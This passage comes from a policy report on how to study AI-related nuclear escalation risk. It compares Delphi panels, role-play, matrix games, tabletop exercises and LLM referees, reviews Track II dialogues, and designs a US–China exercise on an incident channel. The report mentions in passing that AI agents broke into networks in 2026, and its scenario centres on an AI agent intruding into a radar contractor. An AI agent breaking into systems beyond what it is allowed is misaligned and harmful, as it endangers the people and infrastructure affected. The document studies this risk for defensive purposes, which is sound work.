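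Detailed scenarios also distort people's sense of probability. In research for Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), experts who worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan raised the chances of so many outcomes that the totals went well above 100 per cent. The more open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. An expert who starts with a 5 per cent chance of war over Taiwan might read six detailed routes to it and give each one 3 per cent, raising the total to 18 per cent without learning anything new about China.

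Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a related error in judgements about conflict. In 1982 they asked some professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, but the typical estimate was 0.47 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first, because an invasion made the break in relations easier to imagine.

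Organisers can limit both errors by collecting estimates before anyone reads a scenario and by requiring the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent. Scenarios may still be worth some distortion, because a grid makes experts spend time on futures in which their own view of the world is wrong. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock's experts nearly always calculated the odds as if their view were correct.

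### Anonymous estimates

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer a questionnaire separately. The organiser then sends everyone the group's median estimate, the spread and the reasons people gave, without names, and the experts may revise their answers. This usually takes two to four rounds. Because the answers are anonymous, experts can disagree with a famous colleague or change their minds without doing so in public.

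In one of the first panels, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. The range narrowed greatly over five rounds, but nobody could check whether the estimates had become more accurate.

Delphi does fairly well where researchers can check its accuracy. Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. The findings come from outside conflict, and many of the studies used students and questions with known answers.

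The main obstacle to using Delphi for nuclear risk is that there are no known answers to check estimates against. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude that experts' probabilities are commonly invalid when they lack background data or can't learn from outcomes. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, are more hopeful about forecasting unique political events, but Tetlock's forecasting tournaments used questions that were settled within months or a few years. A panel on escalation could practise on such questions, such as whether two armed forces will hold talks by June. Its members would learn how overconfident they are, although skill at these questions may not carry over to nuclear ones.

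### Acting out the other side

Kesten Green tested role-play on real past conflicts by giving people short, disguised descriptions of the disputes, assigning them the roles of the parties and letting them interact until they reached a decision. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) compared the results with other forecasts of the same eight conflicts.

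| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students using their own judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically | 102 | 31% |
| Role-play | 105 | 62% |

Imagining the other side's position doesn't seem to improve forecasts much. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked people to put themselves in each party's place and forecast the decision. Novices were right 33 per cent of the time and naval postgraduate students 31 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for guessing. Groups of novices who acted out nine conflicts were right 60 per cent of the time. Acting out a conflict probably helps because one person can't easily work out several rounds of moves between people who want different things.

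Armstrong had long promoted role-play, so sceptics might suspect that the design favoured it, but Armstrong (2002) argued in *Assessing Game Theory* that the biases in an earlier round favoured the game theorists. A more serious limitation is that the hundreds of forecasts covered only eight or nine conflicts, so a few that happened to suit role-play could raise its average a lot. Most of the conflicts were labour or business disputes, such as one over nurses' pay. One concerned river water in the Middle East, and none involved nuclear weapons or AI. Even at its best, role-play got about four forecasts in ten wrong.

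The novices' success seems to conflict with professional guidance. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* calls for qualified players and says that little scientific evidence supports using uninformed ones. Both may be right, because some roles require more knowledge than others. After reading a page about the dispute, anyone can play a nurse who wants more pay, but a player who doesn't know what an early-warning radar can detect will make a poor missile commander.

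A matrix game adds structured argument to role-play. On each turn, a player announces an action, the intended result and a few reasons why it should work. The other players give reasons why it might fail. The group or an umpire then judges the odds, and dice may settle the outcome. *Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) draws on experience going back to 1988.

*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes the method Mouat usually uses in professional games. On every move, participants write down the odds separately and reveal them together. In groups of fewer than about 20, Mouat uses the middle estimate so that one extreme view doesn't decide the result. Mouat also records the spread, because disagreement between experts is a finding too. This is in effect a quick Delphi round without anonymity.

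The result is a story with arguments attached to each step. Fluent speakers have an advantage, and a group that shares a mistaken belief will treat it as fact. The open format also makes misperception hard to simulate, since a player who has heard the umpire say that a warning is false can't be fooled by it. The umpire should tell each player only what the real official would know.

### From discussion to wargame

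In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator reads out a scenario in stages and asks participants what they would do. Each new piece of information is called an inject. The exercise usually produces a list of gaps, such as two agencies each expecting the other to call Beijing.

*Expert-derived recommendations for designing and facilitating tabletop crisis exercises* (2024) reports a three-round Delphi study with 16 specialists in crisis exercises. The specialists agreed on 29 of 40 features of design and delivery. They considered clear objectives, good facilitation and a good debriefing critical, but didn't think realism was essential. They disagreed about how much say the sponsor should have and how far to hold participants accountable. These findings are experienced practitioners' opinions about crises in general, and they don't show which exercises improve performance.

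The main weakness of a tabletop exercise is that the next scripted event often happens whatever the participants decide, so they can promise to stay calm without facing an opponent who takes advantage of it. Wargame players usually do face such an opponent. But according to the NATO handbook, some refuse to make decisions because they fear looking foolish, so organisers have to make it safe to fail.

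Wargames have led to discoveries about war. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* describes how a Royal Navy unit, set up in 1942, played out night attacks by German submarines on convoys. The games suggested that the submarines were slipping in among the merchant ships, rather than firing from outside the convoy as the navy had assumed, and this proved correct. The unit could check its theory against new attacks, but nobody can check a theory about nuclear decisions that way.

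Without such a check, one dramatic game can have too much influence. According to the European Leadership Network, Proud Prophet, a 1983 American game that ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The lesson may well have been right, but one game can only show that an outcome is plausible. The British handbook warns against drawing lessons from a single run and recommends that most games be small, cheap and frequent.

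Experimental wargames deal with this by repeating a simplified game many times and changing one factor at random, as Schneider did with the tool for hacking nuclear command systems. This allows a comparison between groups but requires many players. If 10 per cent of teams without an AI adviser would order a strike, compared with 30 per cent of teams with one, organisers would need about 62 teams in each group for a four in five chance of detecting the difference. With five players per team, that is more than 600 people. Simplifying the game enough to repeat it also removes some of the surprises that make wargames useful.

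### One question in three formats

In a hypothetical meeting, 12 American and Chinese specialists discuss how a false AI warning could lead to a strike. The results below are invented to show what each format would give them.

They begin with a **premortem**. The facilitator announces that the United States has bombed a Chinese missile base because an AI system wrongly reported preparations for an attack. After ten minutes of writing, the specialists have a list of causes:

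- An ally repeated the American warning, and analysts in Washington counted it as a separate source.
- Somebody cut the word "possible" from a summary.
- The duty officer had wrongly dismissed two warnings that month and didn't dare dismiss a third.
- Beijing had stopped answering the military line over an unrelated quarrel.

Officials could check for most of these problems straight away. The list doesn't indicate which of them matters most.

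The **Delphi** panel breaks the path into steps. Each estimate assumes that the previous step has happened.

| Step after a false warning in a crisis | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers tell leaders it is credible | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Leaders order a strike | 1% | 5% | 15% |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives a 0.2 per cent chance of a strike. The lowest estimates give 0.002 per cent and the highest 6 per cent, so the total is too uncertain to plan with. The disagreement about the second step is more useful because it points to something governments could check in their own networks. In their written reasons, the people who chose high figures expect one AI model to process the data from every sensor, while those who chose low figures expect separate systems.

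In the **matrix game**, the player acting as the American commander responds to the warning by moving bombers closer to China. The group puts the odds of success at 80 per cent, and the move succeeds. The Chinese player sees the bombers and moves missile launchers out of their bases. The AI system now reports that China is dispersing its launchers, and this time the report is correct. Japan's player makes the news public, which makes it harder for the American president to back down.

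The game produced a route to war that the other formats missed, in which a precaution makes a false warning come true. Participants in the premortem looked for reasons people believed the mistake, and the Delphi questions covered only cases where the warning stayed false. Another group might have kept the bombers at home, so the game doesn't show how likely this route is.

### What language models can add

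Large language models can do much of the preparation that makes games expensive. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write scenarios and injects, prepare answers to questions players may ask, and look for contradictions that would lead players to argue with the scenario. During a game, a model could critique players' thinking and help them work through a rival's likely responses. Afterwards, it could sort hundreds of pages of notes and flag where players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. People would still have to check those passages against the notes.

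The US Army War College (2026) has tried using AI models to help referee a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Instructors uploaded both teams' plans, and the model looked for points where the plans collided, suggested results and drafted reports. Students received a detailed report 30 to 60 minutes after the instructors' first verbal summary. The instructors decided the outcome of major battles and had to correct details the model had made up. They judged the trial a success and want a game simple enough for 400 students.

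An AI's ability to make things up can be useful in a fictional scenario. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the CIA ran with In-Q-Tel, a company that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. Six players each had an AI assistant with a set temperament, such as "Pacifist" or "Aggressor". The assistants could write plausible details about invented countries from very little background. Three-quarters of the players who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Only a handful of people answered, though, and they may have had good reason not to consider those options. Long answers put players off, and only the most experienced user asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

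A more ambitious use of AI models is to have them play out a whole crisis many times. Writing for RUSI, Leo Keay describes running hundreds of simulations, under varying conditions, of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035. Nuclear weapons tended to enter the simulations when a side was about to lose the regional war, before its survival was at stake. Keay reports that tabletop exercises showed a similar pattern. But Keay had given the model findings from wargames, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if the two methods were independent.

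### Where models narrow or distort thinking

AI models produce good ideas that resemble each other. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from people and models for products that college students might buy. The models' ideas were seven times as likely as people's to be in the top 10 per cent, ranked by what customers said they would buy, but they were less varied as a set. That trade-off suits a company that needs one good product, but variety matters more to a group looking for overlooked routes to war.

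Starting a new chat doesn't solve the problem. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that separate sessions with a model tend to give less varied ideas than separate people do. Terwiesch and colleagues recovered much of the variety by combining models from different companies, giving each request a different persona or constraint, and asking for 1,000 ideas instead of 100, but the models still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored. *IDEAFix* (2026), however, found that models from different companies converged on similar ideas even when the instructions asked for novelty.

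All this research is about creativity in general, and nobody has shown that the same narrowing affects escalation scenarios. But people could easily guard against it by writing their own lists first and then asking several models what is missing. If the model writes first, its suggestions may limit the discussion.

Models' own tendencies also affect how they play their roles. In tests for the CIA game, a small model called Mistral 7B kept drifting towards diplomacy whatever temperament it was given, while the models in Payne's nuclear games never made a concession. Touchent found that a model's choices can depend on the language of its instructions. An American team that has a model play Xi Jinping in English may therefore learn more about the model than about Xi, and may not notice if the performance fits its expectations.

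Using a model as referee is riskier still, because the referee's rulings shape the rest of the game. Epstein tested AI referees on 378 moves from nine scripted games about the Hugging Face intrusion, keeping the dice rolls fixed. Running a referee a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of the outcomes when it could adjust odds set by a rulebook, and 14 to 16 per cent when it set the odds itself. If each ruling had a 15 per cent chance of changing, a game with 12 rulings would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one different outcome on a second run.

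Totals can hide changes in individual rulings. Compared with the rulebook, a panel of four AI referees changed 40 of the 378 outcomes, but the total number of successful moves changed by only eight because most changes cancelled out. In a crisis game, one changed ruling could decide whether a ship sinks. Epstein measured whether the rulings were consistent, not whether they were right. In the first trial, the Army War College let its model choose the criteria for judging plans, and it favoured criteria such as decisiveness and working with allies. Organisers who want a different emphasis have to write it down, and people should make the rulings that determine how the story develops.

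### Choosing a format

The group sizes and times below are rules of thumb.

| Format | Best for | Group size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open brainstorming | Warming up and hearing each other's concerns | 3 to 6 | 15 to 30 minutes |
| Nominal group technique | Many ideas, with a rough ranking | 5 to 10 | 1 to 2 hours |
| Premortem | Causes of failure that people hesitate to mention | 5 to 15 | About 1 hour |
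| Scenario grid | Testing a remedy in different futures | 8 to 20 | Half a day to 2 days |
| Delphi | Estimates, and the reasons experts disagree | 10 to 30 | 3 to 8 weeks, mostly waiting |
| Matrix game | Moves, countermoves and unexpected routes | 6 to 15 | 2 to 4 hours |
| Tabletop exercise | Gaps in procedures and contacts | 8 to 25 | 2 hours to a day |
| Experimental wargame | Measuring the effect of one factor | Often 100 or more teams | Months or years |

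## How could a civil-society platform run such work?

An exercise about a crisis between rivals teaches more when both sides take part, but governments find it hard to bring them together. When American and Chinese officials held their only formal talks on AI under Joe Biden, in Geneva in May 2024, the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who runs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, calls the meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026).

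A civil-society platform, meaning a standing programme run by a non-governmental body, has more freedom. Its guests speak only for themselves, so they can talk through a war between their countries without committing anyone to a position. It can include AI companies, whose agents caused the break-ins of 2026, and people from countries that would suffer in an American–Chinese war. In the same conversation, David Edelman of MIT points out that "intergovernmental" generally means companies and civil society are not invited. A platform can also publish what it learns.

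But the platform's experts mostly don't know how real warning networks are built, and those who do can't discuss it. The platform also can't promise anything on a government's behalf, and officials are free to ignore it. For example, neither government has endorsed the red lines that Sisson and Jiang proposed.

### The Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are the most studied attempt at this kind of work. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the businessman Cyrus Eaton had offered to host them. Participants come as individuals and talk mostly off the record, according to Rethinking Security (2025).

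Their best-known claim to influence concerns missile defence. In the 1960s American scientists came to think missiles that shoot down other missiles were dangerous. A rival could overwhelm the defences cheaply by building more warheads. In a crisis, the side that struck first would face a weakened retaliation, which its defences might stop. In the earlier calculation of crisis stability, the weaker retaliation lowers F, the loss from striking first.

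At the 1964 conference in India, the Soviet physicist Mikhail Millionshchikov argued that his country should have such defences. According to British Pugwash (2025), he later recorded that he had privately changed his mind at a Pugwash meeting that year, and he opposed the defences publicly in 1969. Arms talks opened a month later and led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which strictly limited missile defences.

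A case study by Rani on the Effective Altruism Forum examines each step in this story, drawing largely on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. The evidence that the meetings changed Soviet scientists' minds is strong. When the conferences began, Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy, and an argument about Soviet interests was more persuasive from a trusted colleague than from an American journal. But the conferences didn't produce a new idea in this case, because the Americans arrived with the argument ready.

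It is much less certain that the scientists then changed their government's mind. They could reach Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, but there is very little record of what they said, and the leaders also heard the argument from American officials. Rani thinks two explanations are about equally likely. Soviet leaders may already have concluded that missile defence wouldn't work, in which case they would have signed anyway. Or they may still have had hopes for it, which would make the scientists' warnings crucial.

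Other claims about Pugwash's influence need similar care. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, reports that people who helped negotiate the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests credited Pugwash. In slides published by Pugwash (2025), the physicist Frank von Hippel calls that ban an environmental treaty, not an arms-control one, and notes how much the public had become concerned about fallout. Slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, show a 1972 Soviet document in which Millionshchikov traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, though he had an obvious interest in making the conferences look useful. Rubinson notes in *Pugwash literature review* (2019) that the privacy of the meetings also makes their influence hard to study.

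### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The nearest modern equivalent is the dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began in Beijing in October 2019. It had met 14 times by June 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Recent rounds, in Munich and Dubai, brought together 30 to 40 people or slightly more.

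Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists a Chinese team that includes two retired senior colonels, a specialist in military law, an expert on how people interact with computers, and a few members "who prefer not to be identified". Colin Kahl has led the American side. Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that a director from Anthropic chaired a session at the February 2025 round in Munich.

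The organisers published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, explains in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) that this reduced the pressure, and that dinners and side conversations built enough trust to survive the move online during the pandemic. Before the early rounds, the two sides also exchanged memos on how AI fails, which Meserole thinks had the most impact. The memos weakened one reason for officials to rush, the belief that the other side doesn't understand the dangers and will therefore rush too.

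Jacquelyn Schneider wrote many of the scenarios. The early ones were short hypothetical cases in which nobody could tell whether the United States or China had caused an accident. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams. The two sides also took turns writing scenarios, and the differences between them showed what each side feared most. At the Dubai round in November 2025, the exercises covered armed groups and other non-state actors, and AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025).

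The most tangible product is the pair of glossaries. By early 2024 the Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and they had agreed on joint interpretations of 25. Kahl notes with pride that the participants agreed on human control of nuclear launches before Biden and Xi endorsed the principle. The dialogue may well have helped, but human control was already American policy. In April 2024, a month before the Geneva talks that went badly, the organisers published advice for both governments in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024).

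Critics also object to who takes part. China-US Focus argues that most participants in such talks on AI have been foreign policy and military professionals, with few technical experts or company representatives.

### A Washington workshop and five regional consultations

On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, two American non-profit groups, held a one-day roundtable in Washington on AI and nuclear risk. More than 60 people came from government, companies, universities, think tanks and charitable foundations, and a Democratic senator and a Republican congressman also gave their views. Everyone received two short papers beforehand, one by Ankit Panda.

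According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants sorted uses of AI in nuclear forces into eight kinds, from research and maintenance to directing the forces themselves, and thought the risks varied enormously from one kind to another. One panellist argued that slowness can be useful because the time diplomats take to talk gives a crisis a chance to cool. Participants also said that officials often don't know what current models can do, while developers don't know how nuclear operations work.

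The organisers turned the discussion into a list of policy options that no participant had to endorse. This let serving officials and company staff take part, but it also hid how many people supported each option. The report appeared within a month or so, but there is no public evidence that it has changed a policy.

The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, offers a model for much wider participation, although it is not a civil-society body. In 2025 it ran five regional consultations on military AI for Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands, held in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. States sent delegations, and companies, academics and civil-society groups joined parts of the programme, including a tabletop exercise.

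Players in the exercise acted as officials with two months to buy three AI systems during a fictional conflict. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* explains that each player voted for three of ten safeguards for each system. Attendance differed between regions, so UNIDIR converted the votes into shares. Participants in Islamabad strongly favoured taking over maintenance from the supplier and gave almost no votes to outside audits, while those in Geneva were open to audits and cared little about maintenance. Afina treats these figures as indicative because the attendees don't represent their regions.

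The consultations fed into the 2026 REAIM summit in Spain, but they may be more useful in the long run for showing whose worries are missing from American–Chinese talks. African states, for instance, worried most about armed groups acquiring AI.

### Choosing a question and the people

A platform could borrow from all of these. Its first task is to find a question that officials have not yet settled and that is small enough to study. For example, it could study whether an incident channel makes leaders less likely to escalate when they find a foreign company's AI agent inside the computer systems of a contractor for their early-warning system. Asking how AI will affect nuclear stability would be too broad. Officials in Washington and Beijing still have to decide how the channel between them will work. Chinese experts also seem interested in such work. According to the newsletter aisafetychina,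 Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, urged the two countries in May 2026 to run joint or parallel scenario exercises.

A hypothetical programme has 48 players in 12 groups of four: 18 Americans, 18 Chinese and 12 people from third countries such as Japan, India and Singapore. Each group has one third-country player. Six groups also have two Americans and one Chinese player, and the other six have one American and two Chinese players. The organisers draw lots to give an incident channel to three groups of each kind. Otherwise, a difference between groups with and without the channel might reflect their mix of nationalities.

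Each group also needs a network or AI engineer, a former officer and a former diplomat, so about a third of the invitations should go to technical people. The organisers probably won't balance nationality and profession perfectly. They should also invite sceptics of cooperation, because a group made up of people who already favour hotlines will tend to use one.

Preparation would take about six months. American and Chinese writers draft the scenario separately, then compare and merge their drafts. Each team also writes two pages, from public sources, on how its country would normally handle an intruder in a defence contractor. A lawyer checks the material, and two groups of volunteers test the scenario for plot holes. Players receive only a short briefing, since few busy people read a long one.

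### The day of the exercise

All 12 groups play the crisis team of Country A, which is in a naval standoff with Country B. Both countries have nuclear weapons. Organisers play Country B from a script, so every group faces the same events. The players know that some details vary between groups, but not which ones.

| Time in the room | Hour in the story | What all groups learn | What groups with a channel also learn | What they must decide |
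|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.00 | 0 | A contractor that maintains software for A's early-warning radars has found an intruder, who came through servers rented by a company in B | They may send B's incident desk a question | Whether to disconnect the contractor, and whom to tell |
| 11.00 | 4 | One of A's three radars went dark for 20 minutes. Engineers don't know whether the intruder or their own repairs caused it | B's desk has no answer yet and promises another message by hour 10 | Whether to change the alert level of any forces |
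| 12.00 | 10 | A second radar fails. A newspaper in B reports that a local company has stopped an AI agent that broke into foreign networks | B's desk confirms that the agent did it, lists its accounts and the stolen password, and gives a phone number | Final orders to the armed forces, cyber units and diplomats |

Groups without a channel may call B's embassy, which always replies that it will pass on the question. Each group has 45 minutes to make a decision. Before discussing each new event, every player privately writes down their estimate of the chance that B's government ordered the intrusion.

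The organisers must define escalation in writing in advance. Here, a group escalates if its final orders include military force or a cyberattack against B, or a higher nuclear alert. The Taiwan game, with its very broad definition, showed how much this matters. Two people who don't know which groups had a channel should classify the orders.

The debrief takes the whole afternoon. Players first spend ten minutes writing down what nearly changed their minds, then each group describes its sharpest disagreement. Next, the organisers give every group the material that the other half received and ask the players what they would have done differently. These answers inform the discussion but don't count towards the results, because the players now know how the scenario ends. Finally, everyone writes down the hour at which B's silence would start to look like guilt. These estimates would help officials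 set a deadline for first messages.

The design tests the channel under favorable conditions, since B's desk answers promptly and honestly. Real hotlines have failed because nobody answered, so a later session could give some groups a channel that stops responding.

### What 12 groups can show

Suppose five of the six groups without a channel escalate, but only two of the six with one do. Even a difference this large could easily be due to luck.

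Fisher's exact test measures how easily. Assume that the channel made no difference, so that the same seven groups would have escalated whichever half they were in. There are 924 ways to divide 12 groups into two halves of six. In 210 of them, the seven groups that escalate split five and two. In another 14 they split six and one. A gap at least as wide as the one observed, in either direction, therefore comes up in 224 of the 924 divisions:

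p = 224 / 924 ≈ 0.24

A gap this large would appear about one time in four even if the channel had no effect. This doesn't mean there is a 24 per cent chance that the channel has no effect. Researchers usually want p below 0.05, which requires a gap of at least five groups when there are six on each side. Six against two, a gap of four, gives 0.06. The invented result suggests that the channel helps but doesn't prove it.

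If the true rates were as far apart as five in six and two in six, about 18 groups on each side, or 36 groups and 144 players in total, would give a four in five chance of detecting the difference. Flying everyone to one place would be expensive, but a standing platform could send the same script to universities and think tanks in several countries, which would run the sessions locally. This would be one form of the parallel exercises Xiao suggested. The organisers would have to decide the number of groups in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good makes false positives more likely.

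Private estimates add some information, but the estimates of four people who have argued all morning are not independent. The players' reasons may be more useful than the count. For example, if several groups ignored the desk's message because nobody at the contractor could check the password list that day, the remedy is clear whatever the value of p.

### From findings to officials

Rani concludes from the missile-defence case that outsiders have the most influence when they can reach decision-makers and when leaders already have other reasons to want the change. The unfinished incident channel is such an opportunity, but it may not last, so two pages within a fortnight would be more useful than a perfect report a year later.

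Both governments should get the same two pages, since otherwise each might suspect that the other had received more. The American participants brief Washington and the Chinese participants brief Beijing, ideally including the people who will staff the desk as well as their superiors. The organisers should have asked those officials beforehand what they needed to know.

The platform then has to choose between a menu of options, as in Washington, and an agreed text. In October 2025, participants in a separate American–Chinese dialogue on the digital economy issued a joint agreement with recommendations to both governments and a list of delegates (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025). An agreed text shows officials what both sides can accept, but participants bargain over the wording and leave out whatever is awkward. A menu suits the first exercise better because the awkward findings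 are the useful ones at that stage.

A public version and an open discussion can follow after about two months. Brookings held an online event on the official dialogue and the incident channel on 23 November 2026, announced in *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026).

### What to keep private

Many meetings use the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule gives too little protection in a small exercise. If only one Chinese nuclear physicist attended, a quotation from "a Chinese nuclear physicist" identifies the speaker. The platform should publish group decisions without saying who was in each group, and let anyone stay off the list of participants. Note-takers should also avoid online transcription services, which would send the discussion to a company's servers.

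Some findings could help an attacker. If the exercise shows that a forged message with a convincing list of accounts calms almost every group, publishing that result would show a government planning a surprise attack how to gain a few hours. The platform could instead publish the remedy, such as checking every list against the contractor's own records, and leave out how well the forgery worked. Reports should also omit real network layouts, working intrusion methods, and the exact point where former officers said they would raise a nuclear alert.

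The two national teams and a third-country reviewer should check the text before publication. They should be able to remove dangerous details but not embarrassing conclusions, though they will sometimes disagree about whether a passage is dangerous or only embarrassing. A platform that withholds too much loses the advantage it has over governments.

### Money, law and travel

Pugwash shows that a funder can cause problems without dictating anything. Eaton was friendly with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the scientists. He also wanted to speak at the conferences. When the group eventually dropped him, it struggled to replace his money. According to Karnofsky's account, the American branch needed $50,000 in 1963, roughly $410,000 in 2019 prices, and got by on about half that in most years.

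Today's funders have interests too. Andrew Forrest, whose Minderoo Foundation pays for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, gave closing remarks at its Munich round in 2025, though there is no sign that he shaped its findings. The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the Washington workshop, campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI. Microsoft helps support the UNIDIR programme that asked states how much control suppliers should keep. All three arrangements are public, but a platform should do more than disclose its funding. It should also have several funders and keep them out of writing the scenario and approving the report. If an exercise is about an AI company's mistake, AI companies should provide engineers but should not help fund it.

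The legal risks fall mainly on the participants. The United States put Beijing Institute of Technology on an export-control list in 2020, and one of its professors was on the Chinese team in 2024. American export rules generally don't cover published information, so using only public material removes most of that risk. China widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 to cover documents and data related to national security, a vague category that could include notes from a discussion of warning radars. Former American officials may need permission from their old agencies to publish.

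These are reasons to meet in a third country, as the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue does, and to give participants legal advice and clean laptops for the trip. A third party can also host. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a private mediation group in Geneva, worked with Tsinghua's CISS to run four meetings between Chinese and European experts in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026). No organiser can guarantee safety, so people must be able to withdraw late without explaining why.

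### Do such talks change anything?

Sceptics say that Track II brings together people without power who already agree that talking is good. Chinese participants can't stray far from their government's position, and the dialogue stalls whenever relations get worse. Xiao concedes that tension between the two countries limited progress in the first five years.

Edelman, who has worked in government, replies that officials rarely have time for 100 hours of discussion on one problem. Outsiders can explore ideas that a government may adopt or disown. Hass adds that progress comes in jumps, after meetings where nothing seems to happen. These replies are convincing for unsettled practical details, such as what a first message should contain. They are weaker where governments have already made up their minds. For example, no workshop will persuade either side to stop spying on the other.

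Participants reporting to their governments is less of a problem than it sounds. Soviet officials monitored their Pugwash delegation and tried to use the conferences for propaganda, but doing so also exposed them to the American case against missile defence. A bigger danger is that a participant gives a false impression of how restrained their government would be. Organisers should remind officials that a retired colonel's choices in a game don't guarantee what the colonel's government would do.

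Measuring success is hard because such dialogues are rare, and governments tend to allow them when relations are improving anyway. Rani suggests that most of the benefit may come from a few very successful programmes. If one programme in 50 had a large effect, a funder who backed ten would have about an 82 per cent chance of seeing no large effect. But nobody knows the real rate, and people could use the same reasoning to excuse any failure, so the platform needs smaller tests that could show when its work is failing.

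| When | What to check | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| On the day | Whether players found a gap that nobody had listed beforehand | The gap may exist only in the scenario |
| After three months | Whether officials who work on the channel asked for more detail | Officials take many meetings out of politeness |
| After a year | Whether the channel's rules include a point from the exercise | The officials may have planned it already |
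| After a real incident | Whether anyone used a contact or procedure from the programme | It may never happen, or stay secret |

To check whether officials would have acted anyway, the organisers could list every relevant public proposal before the exercise and ask officials which ones they were already considering. They should claim credit only for ideas that were not on that list, and should still ask the officials where those ideas came from. If nobody responsible for the channel has used or questioned any of the findings within two years, the platform should change its question or return the money.
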